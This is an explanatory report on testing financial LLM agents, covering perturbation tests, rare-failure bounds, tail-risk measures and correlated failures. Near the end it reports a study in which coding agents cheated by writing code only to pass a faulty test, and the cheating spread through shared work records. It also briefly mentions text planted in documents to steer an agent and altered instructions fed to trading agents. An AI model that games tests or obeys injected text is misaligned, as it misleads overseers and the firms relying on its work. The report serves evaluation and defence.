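The same problem appears in the earlier compliance test. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same decision in all eight runs of every alert, yet only 38% of its decisions matched the expected answers. An agent that dismissed every alert would have scored 50%, because "dismiss" was the expected answer for 25 of the 50. Claude Opus 4 gave the same decision in every run for only 72% of the alerts, but matched 69% of the expected answers. The expected answers were provisional, so the exact scores shouldn't carry much weight.

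*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent's behaviour can be stable whether it consistently succeeds or fails.

#### Evidence that consistency helps

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, including scheduling, calculation, data retrieval and deliberately ambiguous requests. When the models were most consistent in which tools they used and in what order, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were least consistent. Differences in the arguments passed to the tools had no significant relationship with correctness.

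This is compatible with the experiment on the two judges. When a request is ambiguous or difficult, a model may both vary its approach and make more mistakes, so inconsistency and error would be correlated across a mixed set of tasks. But the typed-choice judge seems to have applied the same wrong standard each time, and repeated runs don't reveal that kind of error.

The finding about arguments also needs care in finance because it's an average over everyday tasks, most of which probably still work when the wording varies a little. There is much less room for variation in a name in a sanctions query, and one bad query in a thousand would barely affect the average.

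Disagreement between runs is therefore more useful than agreement. Finding it takes only a few extra runs and no answer key, so the bank could rerun a sample of dismissed alerts and send any with mixed decisions to an analyst. If an alert gets "dismiss" every time, the bank knows only that the decision is stable. To learn whether such decisions are right, it needs cases with known answers, including true sanctions matches that the agent should catch.

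## How should an agent be tested by changing its inputs?

A bank knows the right answer for certain on only a few of its alerts, but it can turn existing alerts into perturbation tests by changing one detail at a time. If testers change a customer's date of birth to match the one on the sanctions list, they know that "dismiss" is now wrong, even if nobody ever established the right answer to the original alert.

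Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they can't easily work out a program's correct output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they run the program on related inputs and check the relation between the outputs rather than each output on its own. For example, a program that rates the mood of film reviews shouldn't rate "The movie is excellent" below "The movie is good", whatever scores it gives them.

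### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Some changes to the inputs should not affect the decision, such as reordering the fields in a customer's profile, renaming an internal identifier or rewording a sentence without altering its meaning. If the decision changes anyway, the agent is responding to something irrelevant. Other changes should affect the decision, such as a new date of birth, an expired offer or a missing document, and an agent that still makes the same decision has overlooked something.

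Here are five invented tests for a sanctions alert that the agent should dismiss. The listed person was born on 3 July 1961 and the customer on 12 May 1974.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the profile's fields | Still "dismiss" |
| Give the customer a new internal number throughout the file | Still "dismiss" |
| Change the customer's date of birth to 3 July 1961 | "Investigate" or "escalate" |
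| Remove the customer's date of birth | "Investigate" |
| Make every sanctions check time out | "Investigate" |

A bank needs both kinds of test, because an agent that dismissed every alert would pass the first two. Stability alone can also favour a weaker model. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues gave seven models reworded versions of 19 science, maths and economics problems. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, kept nearly the same score in 80% of cases, against 51% for Hermes-4-70B. But Hermes-4-70B's solutions were closer to the reference solutions on average.

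Cases with missing evidence deserve tests of their own. Khatchadourian's comparison of two AI judges, described earlier, included such cases. This is how often each judge allowed the action:

| Version | Right answer | Typed-choice judge | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Allow | 67 of 107 | 106 of 106 |
| Forbidden | Block | 0 of 106 | 2 of 103 |
| Missing evidence | Review | 36 of 108 | 6 of 107 |

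The typed-choice judge never allowed a forbidden action, but it blocked 40 of the 107 permitted requests and allowed a third of the requests that lacked a necessary fact. A bank that tested only forbidden actions, and not the other versions, would have preferred this judge because it would have missed those errors.

### Why testers should write down the expected result first

Recording the expected result before each run keeps testers from explaining away the agent's answer after they see it. Without that record, they might excuse an answer that flips when the prompt is reworded as a response to the new emphasis, or praise an answer that stays the same when a date changes as stable.

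Writing down the expected decision for each change also forces testers to work out what the change means. In the March alert, rewriting "07/03/1961" as "7 March 1961" changes the customer's date of birth if the source system puts the month first, even though it looks like a formatting edit. A tester who has to write "same decision" beside that change will need to look up the date format.

De Zarzà and colleagues added a contrast with a different scenario or a common misconception to each problem. Every family of models did worse on some of these versions, and the largest fall in score was 0.45 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. This result is hard to interpret because the paper lists the change among those that preserve meaning, but elsewhere calls it a control that alters meaning. If the meaning of the question changed, a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

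#### One change at a time

Khatchadourian's referral test shows how hard it is to change only one thing. It used two moments from a single banking task in which an assistant proposed letting a customer refer someone for a product. The test varied whether the date was missing, before the offer expired or after it expired, and whether the assistant's written rationale was included. The two judges each saw all 12 versions ten times, making 240 requests.

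After expiry, the generative judge blocked all 40 requests. The typed-choice judge approved 18 of the 20 requests with the rationale and 1 of the 20 without it. When the date was missing, it approved all 40, though it should have sent them for review.

Only the comparison of "before" with "after" changed the date alone. Adding a date to a version without one also added the record of a tool call, and removing the rationale also shortened the input. A follow-up could replace the rationale with unrelated text of the same length. If approvals stayed at 1 in 20, input length would be unlikely to explain that rate.

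Testers also need to count the runs that produce no answer. When the date was missing, the generative judge allowed 20 requests, sent 3 for review and ran out of space before answering the other 17. It therefore allowed 87% of the requests it answered but only 50% of all 40 requests.

### Comparing flips with plain reruns

In the earlier example, 20 reruns of the unchanged March alert gave 12 "dismiss", 5 "investigate" and 3 "escalate". If those shares are the agent's true probabilities, two new runs would disagree 55.5% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.25² − 0.15²). A single changed answer after reformatting the alert would therefore not show that the format matters.

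Testers can separate the two effects by measuring how often plain reruns disagree. Suppose the bank takes 500 alerts and wants to know whether the layout of the customer profile affects decisions:

1. It runs each original alert twice. The two decisions differ for 30 alerts, or 6%.
2. It runs each alert once with the profile in a new layout and compares the result with the first original run. The decisions differ for 70 alerts, or 14%.
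3. It subtracts the first rate from the second.

excess flip rate = 14% − 6% = 8 percentage points

The new layout therefore accounts for about 40 of the 70 flips. The 14% also includes ordinary variation, so reporting it alone would overstate the layout's effect.

The estimate is also more precise with more alerts. With 500, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 4 to 12 points, treating the two rates as independent. With 50 alerts and the same percentages, it would run from about −4 to 20 points, so the layout might have no effect.

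The direction of the flips also matters. When the same input is run twice, flips towards "dismiss" should be about as common as flips away from it. If 55 of the 70 flips were towards "dismiss" and 15 were away from it, the new layout would be making the agent close alerts that it would otherwise pass to a person.

Tests that should change the decision need the same comparison. The agent avoided "dismiss" in 8 of 20 runs on the original March file. Suppose testers edit the file so that the dates clearly match, and the agent then avoids "dismiss" in 9 of 20 runs. The edit has barely changed the agent's decisions, but a tester who ran the edited file only once could easily see "investigate" and record a pass. For a true match, the bank would want the agent to avoid "dismiss" in all 20 runs.

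#### Changing only how the input is written

Khatchadourian used a rerun baseline to test the same two judges on 44 moments from simulated banking conversations. Each moment had four versions: the original, one with renamed tool-call identifiers, one with rearranged JSON (a common text format for structured data) and one with both changes. Rearranging the JSON reversed the order of some fields and added spaces, but left every name, number and date unchanged. Khatchadourian ran each judge three times on each version.

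For each judge, Khatchadourian subtracted the disagreement between reruns with unchanged inputs from the flips after each change. The table shows how much higher the result was for the typed-choice judge than for the generative judge.

| Change | Difference in excess flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifiers | +0.9 points | −7.0 to +9.7 |
| Rearranged JSON | +8.3 points | 0.0 to +17.5 |
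| Both | +10.0 points | +0.8 to +20.0 |

The typed-choice judge was probably more sensitive to layout, but the intervals are wide and missing answers prevented the planned significance test. Nobody had established the right decisions for these moments, so a flip could have changed a wrong decision to a right one.

Software between the tester and the model sometimes reformats JSON automatically, which would erase the tester's change before it reached the model. Khatchadourian therefore checked that every altered request still differed from the original when it was sent. A bank can easily make the same check in its log.

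#### What a drop in consistency can mean

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a score that required them to be right across both the variants and repeated tries.

Much of that drop follows from requiring more correct answers. A model that got each variant right 97% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the differences between them didn't affect it. The benchmark also starts from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and it involves no tools, so the 85.8% isn't a forecast for a financial agent. It still shows that a single-try score can hide unreliable performance on simple tasks, which matters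 for a check that a bank repeats 60,000 times a year.

### What a financial test set should include

A test set should cover at least five classes of change. Layout and wording are the easiest to change, but financial agents also encounter bad data, broken tools and falling markets. The expected behaviour below is an example, since each firm has to set its own.

| Class | Example | Expected behaviour |
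|---|---|---|
| Data errors | A price feed shows a large company's shares down 60% overnight | Propose no trade until a second source confirms the price |
| Stale or missing data | The latest accounts in a credit file are three years old | Flag the gap and ask for newer accounts |
| Tool faults | The sanctions check returns only half of its results | Retry, then send the alert to an analyst |
| Misleading content in documents | A borrower's letter contradicts its audited accounts, or contains text meant to steer the agent | Report the contradiction and don't obey the text |
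| Market stress | Prices fall 9% within minutes | Stay within limits on losses and position size |

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested rewording and tool faults on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using everyday tasks such as booking flights and handling returns. Gemini's share of completed tasks fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions contained reworded sentences, irrelevant details and corrections made partway through.

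The harness also affected recovery. The agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults with a simple harness and 35 of 52 with one that made the model reflect on its failures before retrying. Retrying can fix a timeout but not stale data, which may arrive without an error message. A test set therefore needs faults that the agent can't detect from error messages alone.

Gupta judged success by the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat. An agent can therefore pass by taking a different route to the same result, which is sensible for most rewording tests. For the triage agent, the bank should also check the tool calls.

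#### Disturbing one part of a trading agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents by disturbing one component at a time. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded through a replay of one month of US market data covering about 100 large stocks. One agent chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

The table shows each agent's return, its drawdown (the largest fall in portfolio value from a peak) and the largest share of its portfolio that it put into one stock.

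| Agent and condition | Return | Drawdown | Largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free choice:* undisturbed | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Genuine news added | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| False news added | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Instructions altered | 0.9% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Past trades falsified | 1.9% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Current holdings misreported | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| *Fixed sequence:* undisturbed | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
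| Instructions altered | 0.6% | 1.8% | 16% |
| Current holdings misreported | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

A firm that looked only at returns would have missed one of these faults, because the free-choice agent earned more when the software misreported its holdings. The software reported that the agent held none of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying more, and the market happened to rise. The fault shows up in the concentration figure.

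The choice of baseline matters here too. Genuine news had already raised the largest holding to 80%, so the false news mainly reduced the return. The false news appears to have doubled that holding only when the baseline is the undisturbed agent.

The fixed-sequence agent hardly reacted to altered instructions, but it suffered ruinous losses when its software misreported its holdings. The software kept reporting shares the agent didn't have, so the agent kept selling them and built up a huge bet on falling prices while the market rose. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that withstands one kind of disturbance will withstand another.

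In a separate test of data errors, Yan and colleagues fed the free-choice agent a false 61% fall in Microsoft's share price and a similar one in Apple's. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, after a false rebound, it sold everything. On the third day it reasoned as if it still held the Apple shares. A rule requiring a second source for extreme prices would have caught the false prices on the first day.

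These results cover one month and leave out trading fees. This omission is common. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents reported transaction costs. The comparison tables also give one figure per condition, with no spread across repeated runs. The fixed-sequence agent's undisturbed return is 0.91% in one table and 0.99% in another. Its fall to 0.6% under altered instructions could therefore be partly chance, but a 61% loss is much harder to explain that way.

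#### Headlines and market stress

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and scored each on four aspects of robustness: spotting a crash early, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering afterwards. Of the 60 scores, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. The scores are based on the papers' descriptions rather than the behaviour of running agents, and these research prototypes may lack controls a firm would add.

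The review also includes a perturbation test, in which Wang and Saxena gave three models pairs of market snapshots with a holding of 300 shares. The snapshots in each pair were identical except that one included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without the headline. With it, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case, nearly always the whole holding.

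The models clearly responded to the headline, but whether they should have sold depends on the firm's rules. Some human traders would have sold too, and the models had no tool for checking the report. A firm that wants its agent to confirm a report before selling should record that as the expected result and give the agent a way to check.

Market stress tests should also run many agents together, because agents that react alike can make a fall worse. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents that copied DeepSeek's responses deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. With an automatic halt and hard loss limits outside the model, the fall stayed at 9.2%.

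### Do invented changes resemble real ones?

The main objection to perturbation tests is that people invent the changes, so an agent could pass hundreds of tests and still fail on an unusual record from a real system. Khatchadourian acknowledges that invented cases can't show how common such errors are in real financial work. Likewise, the 14% flip rate in the layout example reflects what the bank would see over a year only if layouts really change that way.

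#### Using incident records

One reply is to base the changes on records of real problems. The bank's logs contain the date formats its systems use, the profiles with missing fields and the tool calls that failed. They also show how often each problem occurs. If the sanctions check times out on 1% of alerts, the agent will encounter that fault about 600 times a year, and the bank can weight the test accordingly.

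Famous incidents need more care, because the model may remember them. Wang and Saxena replayed a false 2013 post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. When the post named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hack or called the post a hoax. When they replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test with the original wording would have measured the model's memory more than its judgement.

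Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by using failures that users had posted online to decide what to test, then writing new questions. A bank could likewise keep the structure of an incident but change the names, dates and amounts, which would also keep customers' details out of the test set.

#### Testing near the boundary

Another reply is to test close to the point where the right answer changes. If a rule has a sharp limit, cases on either side have clear answers even if they are artificial. Khatchadourian's forbidden versions included a bonus $50 too high and a verification time one minute late. The earlier business credit card example tested 13 and 17 September, either side of a 15 September cutoff, but not the cutoff day itself. A bank should include that day, after deciding whether the offer was still open on it.

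There is no sharp line between similar names and matching ones, but the bank can look for alerts on which the agent's reruns disagree, such as the March alert. It can also search for wording that flips a decision. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the word that most influences a model's prediction, then deletes it or substitutes a weaker one.

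Someone has to check the results of such a search, because changing the most influential word may also change the meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not a match" should change the answer. A search will also find some flips by chance. If each fresh run has a 6% chance of flipping, a search that tries 20 harmless variants of an alert has a 71% chance of finding at least one flip (1 − 0.94²⁰). The bank should rerun both the original and the variant several times before it counts a flip as a fault.

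Boundary cases are harder than ordinary ones, so an agent will usually fail more often on them than in everyday use. The bank should therefore keep two test sets and report them separately. One is a random sample of ordinary alerts, with input changes made about as often as they occur in the logs. The other contains past incidents and boundary cases, where even one confirmed failure could justify holding the agent back. The random sample will include very few true sanctions matches, so the bank can't use it to estimate how often the agent would miss one.

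## How can rare severe failures be estimated?

Suppose the bank checks 3,000 randomly chosen alerts by hand and finds that the agent didn't wrongly dismiss any true sanctions match. The true failure rate could still be above zero. An agent that fails on one alert in 10,000 would pass this test 74% of the time.

### What a clean test can rule out

If the agent fails on a share *p* of alerts, and the failures are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *n* alerts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out what a clean test rules out, the bank can look for the failure rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

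(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a test of *n* independent runs finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For 3,000 alerts, the bound is 0.1%. The test therefore can't rule out up to 60 wrongly dismissed matches among a year's 60,000 alerts, though it doesn't suggest that there are that many.

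The result looks weaker still once the bank counts only true sanctions matches, since those are the only alerts on which this failure can happen. Suppose 0.5% of alerts are true matches, or 300 a year, ten times as many as in the earlier comparison of two agents. The sample of 3,000 alerts then holds about 15 true matches, and catching all 15 is compatible with a miss rate of 18%.

| True matches tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
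|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To bound the miss rate at 1%, the bank needs 299 true matches without a miss. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 60,000 alerts, or a year's work. If the bank had only 30 true matches a year, collecting 299 would take about ten years.

The bank should therefore sample true matches directly. It can collect confirmed matches from earlier years and add ordinary alerts that testers have edited to create a match. Edited cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. For example, testers could make 300 cases by copying each of 15 real matches 20 times. If the agent treats all the copies of a match alike, the bank has only 15 independent results and the bound is still 18%. A random sample of alerts remains useful for finding severe failures that nobody thought to test for.

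A single miss raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473. If the bank rewrites the agent's instructions after a miss, it can't claim the 1% bound by rerunning the same 299 cases. It needs new ones, because it has adjusted the agent to the old ones.

### How large the losses are

A failure rate counts every failure equally, but missing a match on a $500 transfer may matter much less than missing one on a $2 million transfer. Financial firms commonly use two measures of the size of rare losses. The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed in at least 99% of runs. The 99% conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs.

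Suppose a firm runs an agent on 1,000 past cases and calculates the loss each run would have caused. The loss is zero in 990 runs, $10,000 in each of nine runs and $2 million in the remaining run.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | ($90,000 + $2,000,000) / 1,000 | $2,090 |
| 99% value at risk | 990 of the 1,000 runs lose nothing | $0 |
| 99% conditional value at risk | ($90,000 + $2,000,000) / 10 | $209,000 |

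Value at risk leaves out the losses from the ten worst runs. Conditional value at risk includes them, but about 96% of it comes from one run. If that run had been harmless, the figure would have been $9,000. If a $2 million loss happens once in 1,000 runs on average, a new sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none. The firm could therefore get $9,000 one month and $209,000 the next from an agent that hadn't changed.

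The estimate also depends on the formula. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) defines conditional value at risk as the average of all results at or above the value at risk. In the example above, the value at risk is zero, so the average includes every run and equals the mean, $2,090. Averaging only the worst 1% of runs avoids this problem.

Abhishek and colleagues used the measure to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with other language models scoring the harm in each answer. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their summary table, ranking the models by their worst 5% of answers instead of their average swaps only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Financial losses can be much more uneven than these harm scores, so the average is a riskier guide for a bank than it was in this test.

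### Reaching beyond direct sampling

Direct sampling requires too many runs when failures are rare. To bound a failure rate at 1 in 100,000, a bank would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even then it would have only an upper limit, because "zero is not a rate", as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Researchers have developed several methods that learn more from fewer runs, but each requires an extra assumption or extra access to the model.

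#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

If the agent would dismiss a particular true match once in 1,000 runs, a single run will almost certainly make that case look safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate a probability of failure for each case. They use the highest probabilities to forecast how bad the worst case would be in a much larger set. Applied to true sanctions matches, the method has four steps:

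1. Estimate the probability *p* that the agent dismisses each match, for example by running it many times.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of cases that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the larger number of cases and convert the score back into a probability.

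This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Out of 1,000 matches, the agent dismisses the worst in 1% of runs and the tenth-worst, which is roughly the worst in 100, in 0.1%. On the fitted line, the logarithm of *p* moves a third of the way towards zero each time the number of cases grows tenfold.

| Number of cases | Chance of failure on the worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
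| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in their main test, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

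The method assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude. The method also relies on only ten points, so a different test set can give a different forecast.

For an agent, the first step takes the most computation. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. An agent can reach "dismiss" through many combinations of tool calls and wording, so the bank would have to rerun each case. Estimating a probability of 0.1% takes thousands of runs. The bank could avoid some of these runs by stopping early on cases that are clearly not among the worst.

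#### Approaching the failure in stages

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be broken down into four successive events with a probability of 1 in 10, which are much easier to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea to runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which can be costly. Their software turns 200 random numbers into a short prompt. The method then works like this:

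1. Generate 1,000 prompts, run the model on each and record the length of the answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts. Accept a change only if the new answer also passes the threshold, and otherwise keep the old prompt. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
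4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length.
5. Multiply the share that reaches the target by 1/10 for every threshold along the way.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, in which direct sampling would have found only one or two such answers.

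Eshra and colleagues repeated the method five times in each of four set-ups and compared each average with a direct estimate. All four averages fell within the direct estimates' 95% intervals. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

The probabilities also apply only to these artificial prompts. The software uses a small language model to write them, and switching to a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The 1 in 3,000 figure therefore doesn't predict how often customers would see a runaway answer. To estimate that rate, a bank would need a generator that produces realistic alerts in realistic proportions. Building one is hard, and verifying that its output is realistic is harder.

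It would also need a score that shows when the agent is getting closer to failure. Answer length is already such a score, unlike a choice between "dismiss" and "not dismiss". Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a yes-or-no outcome can't guide a search until the search has already found a failure. For the triage agent, the bank could use the share of 20 reruns that end in "dismiss", which would take 20 times as many runs.

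#### Making failures more common

Testers with access to the model's inner workings can alter it so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. This is called importance sampling. Suppose an altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the original model was 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those failing answers. Each one then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is

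(100 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

Yang and colleagues used this approach for events as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Reichherzer and colleagues worked with models that had received extra training to make a failure rarer. They reversed the effect of that training until the failure became common, measured its rate, and used the measurements to estimate the rate before the reversal. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using around 1,000 labelled runs and a preliminary scan that needed no labels.

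Most banks that rent a model can't do this. Yang and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires two versions of the model and the probability of every possible next token. Long runs cause a further problem because the correction for a whole run is the product of the corrections for each token, so small discrepancies multiply and a few runs can dominate the estimate. An agent that reads files and calls several tools produces far more text than the short answers in most of these tests.

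#### Choosing which cases to repeat

A bank that can only send prompts and read answers can still choose which cases to rerun most. If the agent fails on a case 2% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row but only a 5% chance of passing 150. The bank can't run every case 150 times, so it has to guess which of the apparently safe cases need that many runs.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a way to guess which prompts might still fail after passing a few runs. They ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each and trained a simple model to predict failures from the prompts' wording and meaning. They then ranked the prompts that had not failed and used a separate set of 150 runs per prompt to see which ones could fail.

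| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failed among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Qwen's average share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in the five-run test (7.50%) and the 150-run test (7.54%), so the average did not reveal these failures.

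A much simpler rule, ranking the prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the trained model. The bank could start by rerunning alerts that resemble the March one, with similar names and ambiguous dates.

The method helps find failures, but most of the hidden ones were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts. The failure rate within that tenth also overstates the rate for the whole set. To estimate the overall rate, testers must also sample the remaining prompts at random and weight each group's failure rate by its share of all prompts. With Gemma's figures, that gives 0.1 × 7.1% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 3.8%.

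Errors in grading affect every method described here. In a check of 200 answers, Broadwater and Broadwater's automated grader caught 76% of the failures that a person identified. If the bank's checks caught the same share of failures, the upper bound on the miss rate after 299 true matches with no recorded miss would be about 1.3% instead of 1%.

### Limiting tail risk while the agent works

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail measure to control an agent during a run. The system gives each run one risk budget, which every step draws on. Before each step, it samples several possible results, scores the risk of each and averages the worst, giving the most extreme the most weight. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and prompts the agent for another. After repeated rejections, it stops the run with a safe default response.

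The shared budget can catch a series of steps that would each pass if checked separately. In the triage example, a sanctions query without the middle name might use part of the budget, leaving too little for the agent to dismiss the alert on a low risk score alone.

In simulated attacks on agents, the system reduced the success rate, though many attacks still succeeded. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, attacks succeeded more often on every model in that comparison. This is fair evidence that a control should assess the worst plausible results of a step, but it doesn't show how often severe failures occur. The risk scores come from rules and a language model's judgement, not from actual losses, and a handful of samples per step will rarely include a 1-in-100,000 outcome.

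### When failures aren't independent

The zero-failure bound assumes that test cases are independent, which is wrong when one cause can produce many failures at once. Suppose a formatting fault in the sanctions data appears on one day in 100, and on those days the agent misses every true match. On average, it misses 1% of true matches. If the bank tests 299 true matches on a single day, it has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Testing one match on each of 299 days raises that chance to 95%.

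#### Shared models

A fault in a shared model can affect many agents and firms on the same day. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million on a given day. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that all fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance that ten or more agents fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
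| 99% conditional value at risk | $4.4 million | $100 million |

Nobody could tell these two situations apart by testing one agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that agents built on the same model have a minimum expected shortfall that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. In this analysis, monitoring can't remove that minimum, and firms would have to reduce their shared dependence on one model beforehand. The figures are illustrative, so the paper explains why the minimum exists but doesn't estimate how high it is in practice. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

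Using a different vendor's model as a second check catches fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the similarity may come from answers that had leaked into the training data.

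*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that two models can agree unusually often simply because some questions are easy and others hard, without any deeper connection between the models. That matters for explaining the correlation, but it doesn't help a bank that relies on the second model to catch the first one's errors.

Suppose 10% of true matches are hard, and each of two agents misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each agent's overall miss rate is then 1%. If neither agent influences the other, both miss the same match 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). That is ten times the 0.01% given by multiplying their overall miss rates, which would be correct only if their misses were independent across all matches. The bank should therefore measure how often both agents miss the same match instead of multiplying their separate rates.

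#### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also pass failures on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told them to report any such test and not to cheat by writing code just to pass it.

When working alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see a shared record of each other's work, and software marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

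Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed visible in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

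The effect varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in a bank.

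A failure rate measured on isolated agents may not hold once the agents can read one another's work. Suppose triage agents can look up how earlier alerts were closed. If one agent dismisses a match because two dates look different, and the case system marks the alert as resolved, later agents may treat that shortcut as accepted practice. A bank should therefore test its agents with the kind of shared history they will have in live use, including some wrong decisions.

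When agents influence one another, the bank also has to count each connected group, rather than each agent, as one independent observation. Suppose it ran 12 separate groups of 256 agents and saw no severe failure. Treating all 3,072 agents as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate per agent at 0.1%. But the test produced only 12 independent results, so the chance that a new group would contain a severe failure could still be as high as 22%.

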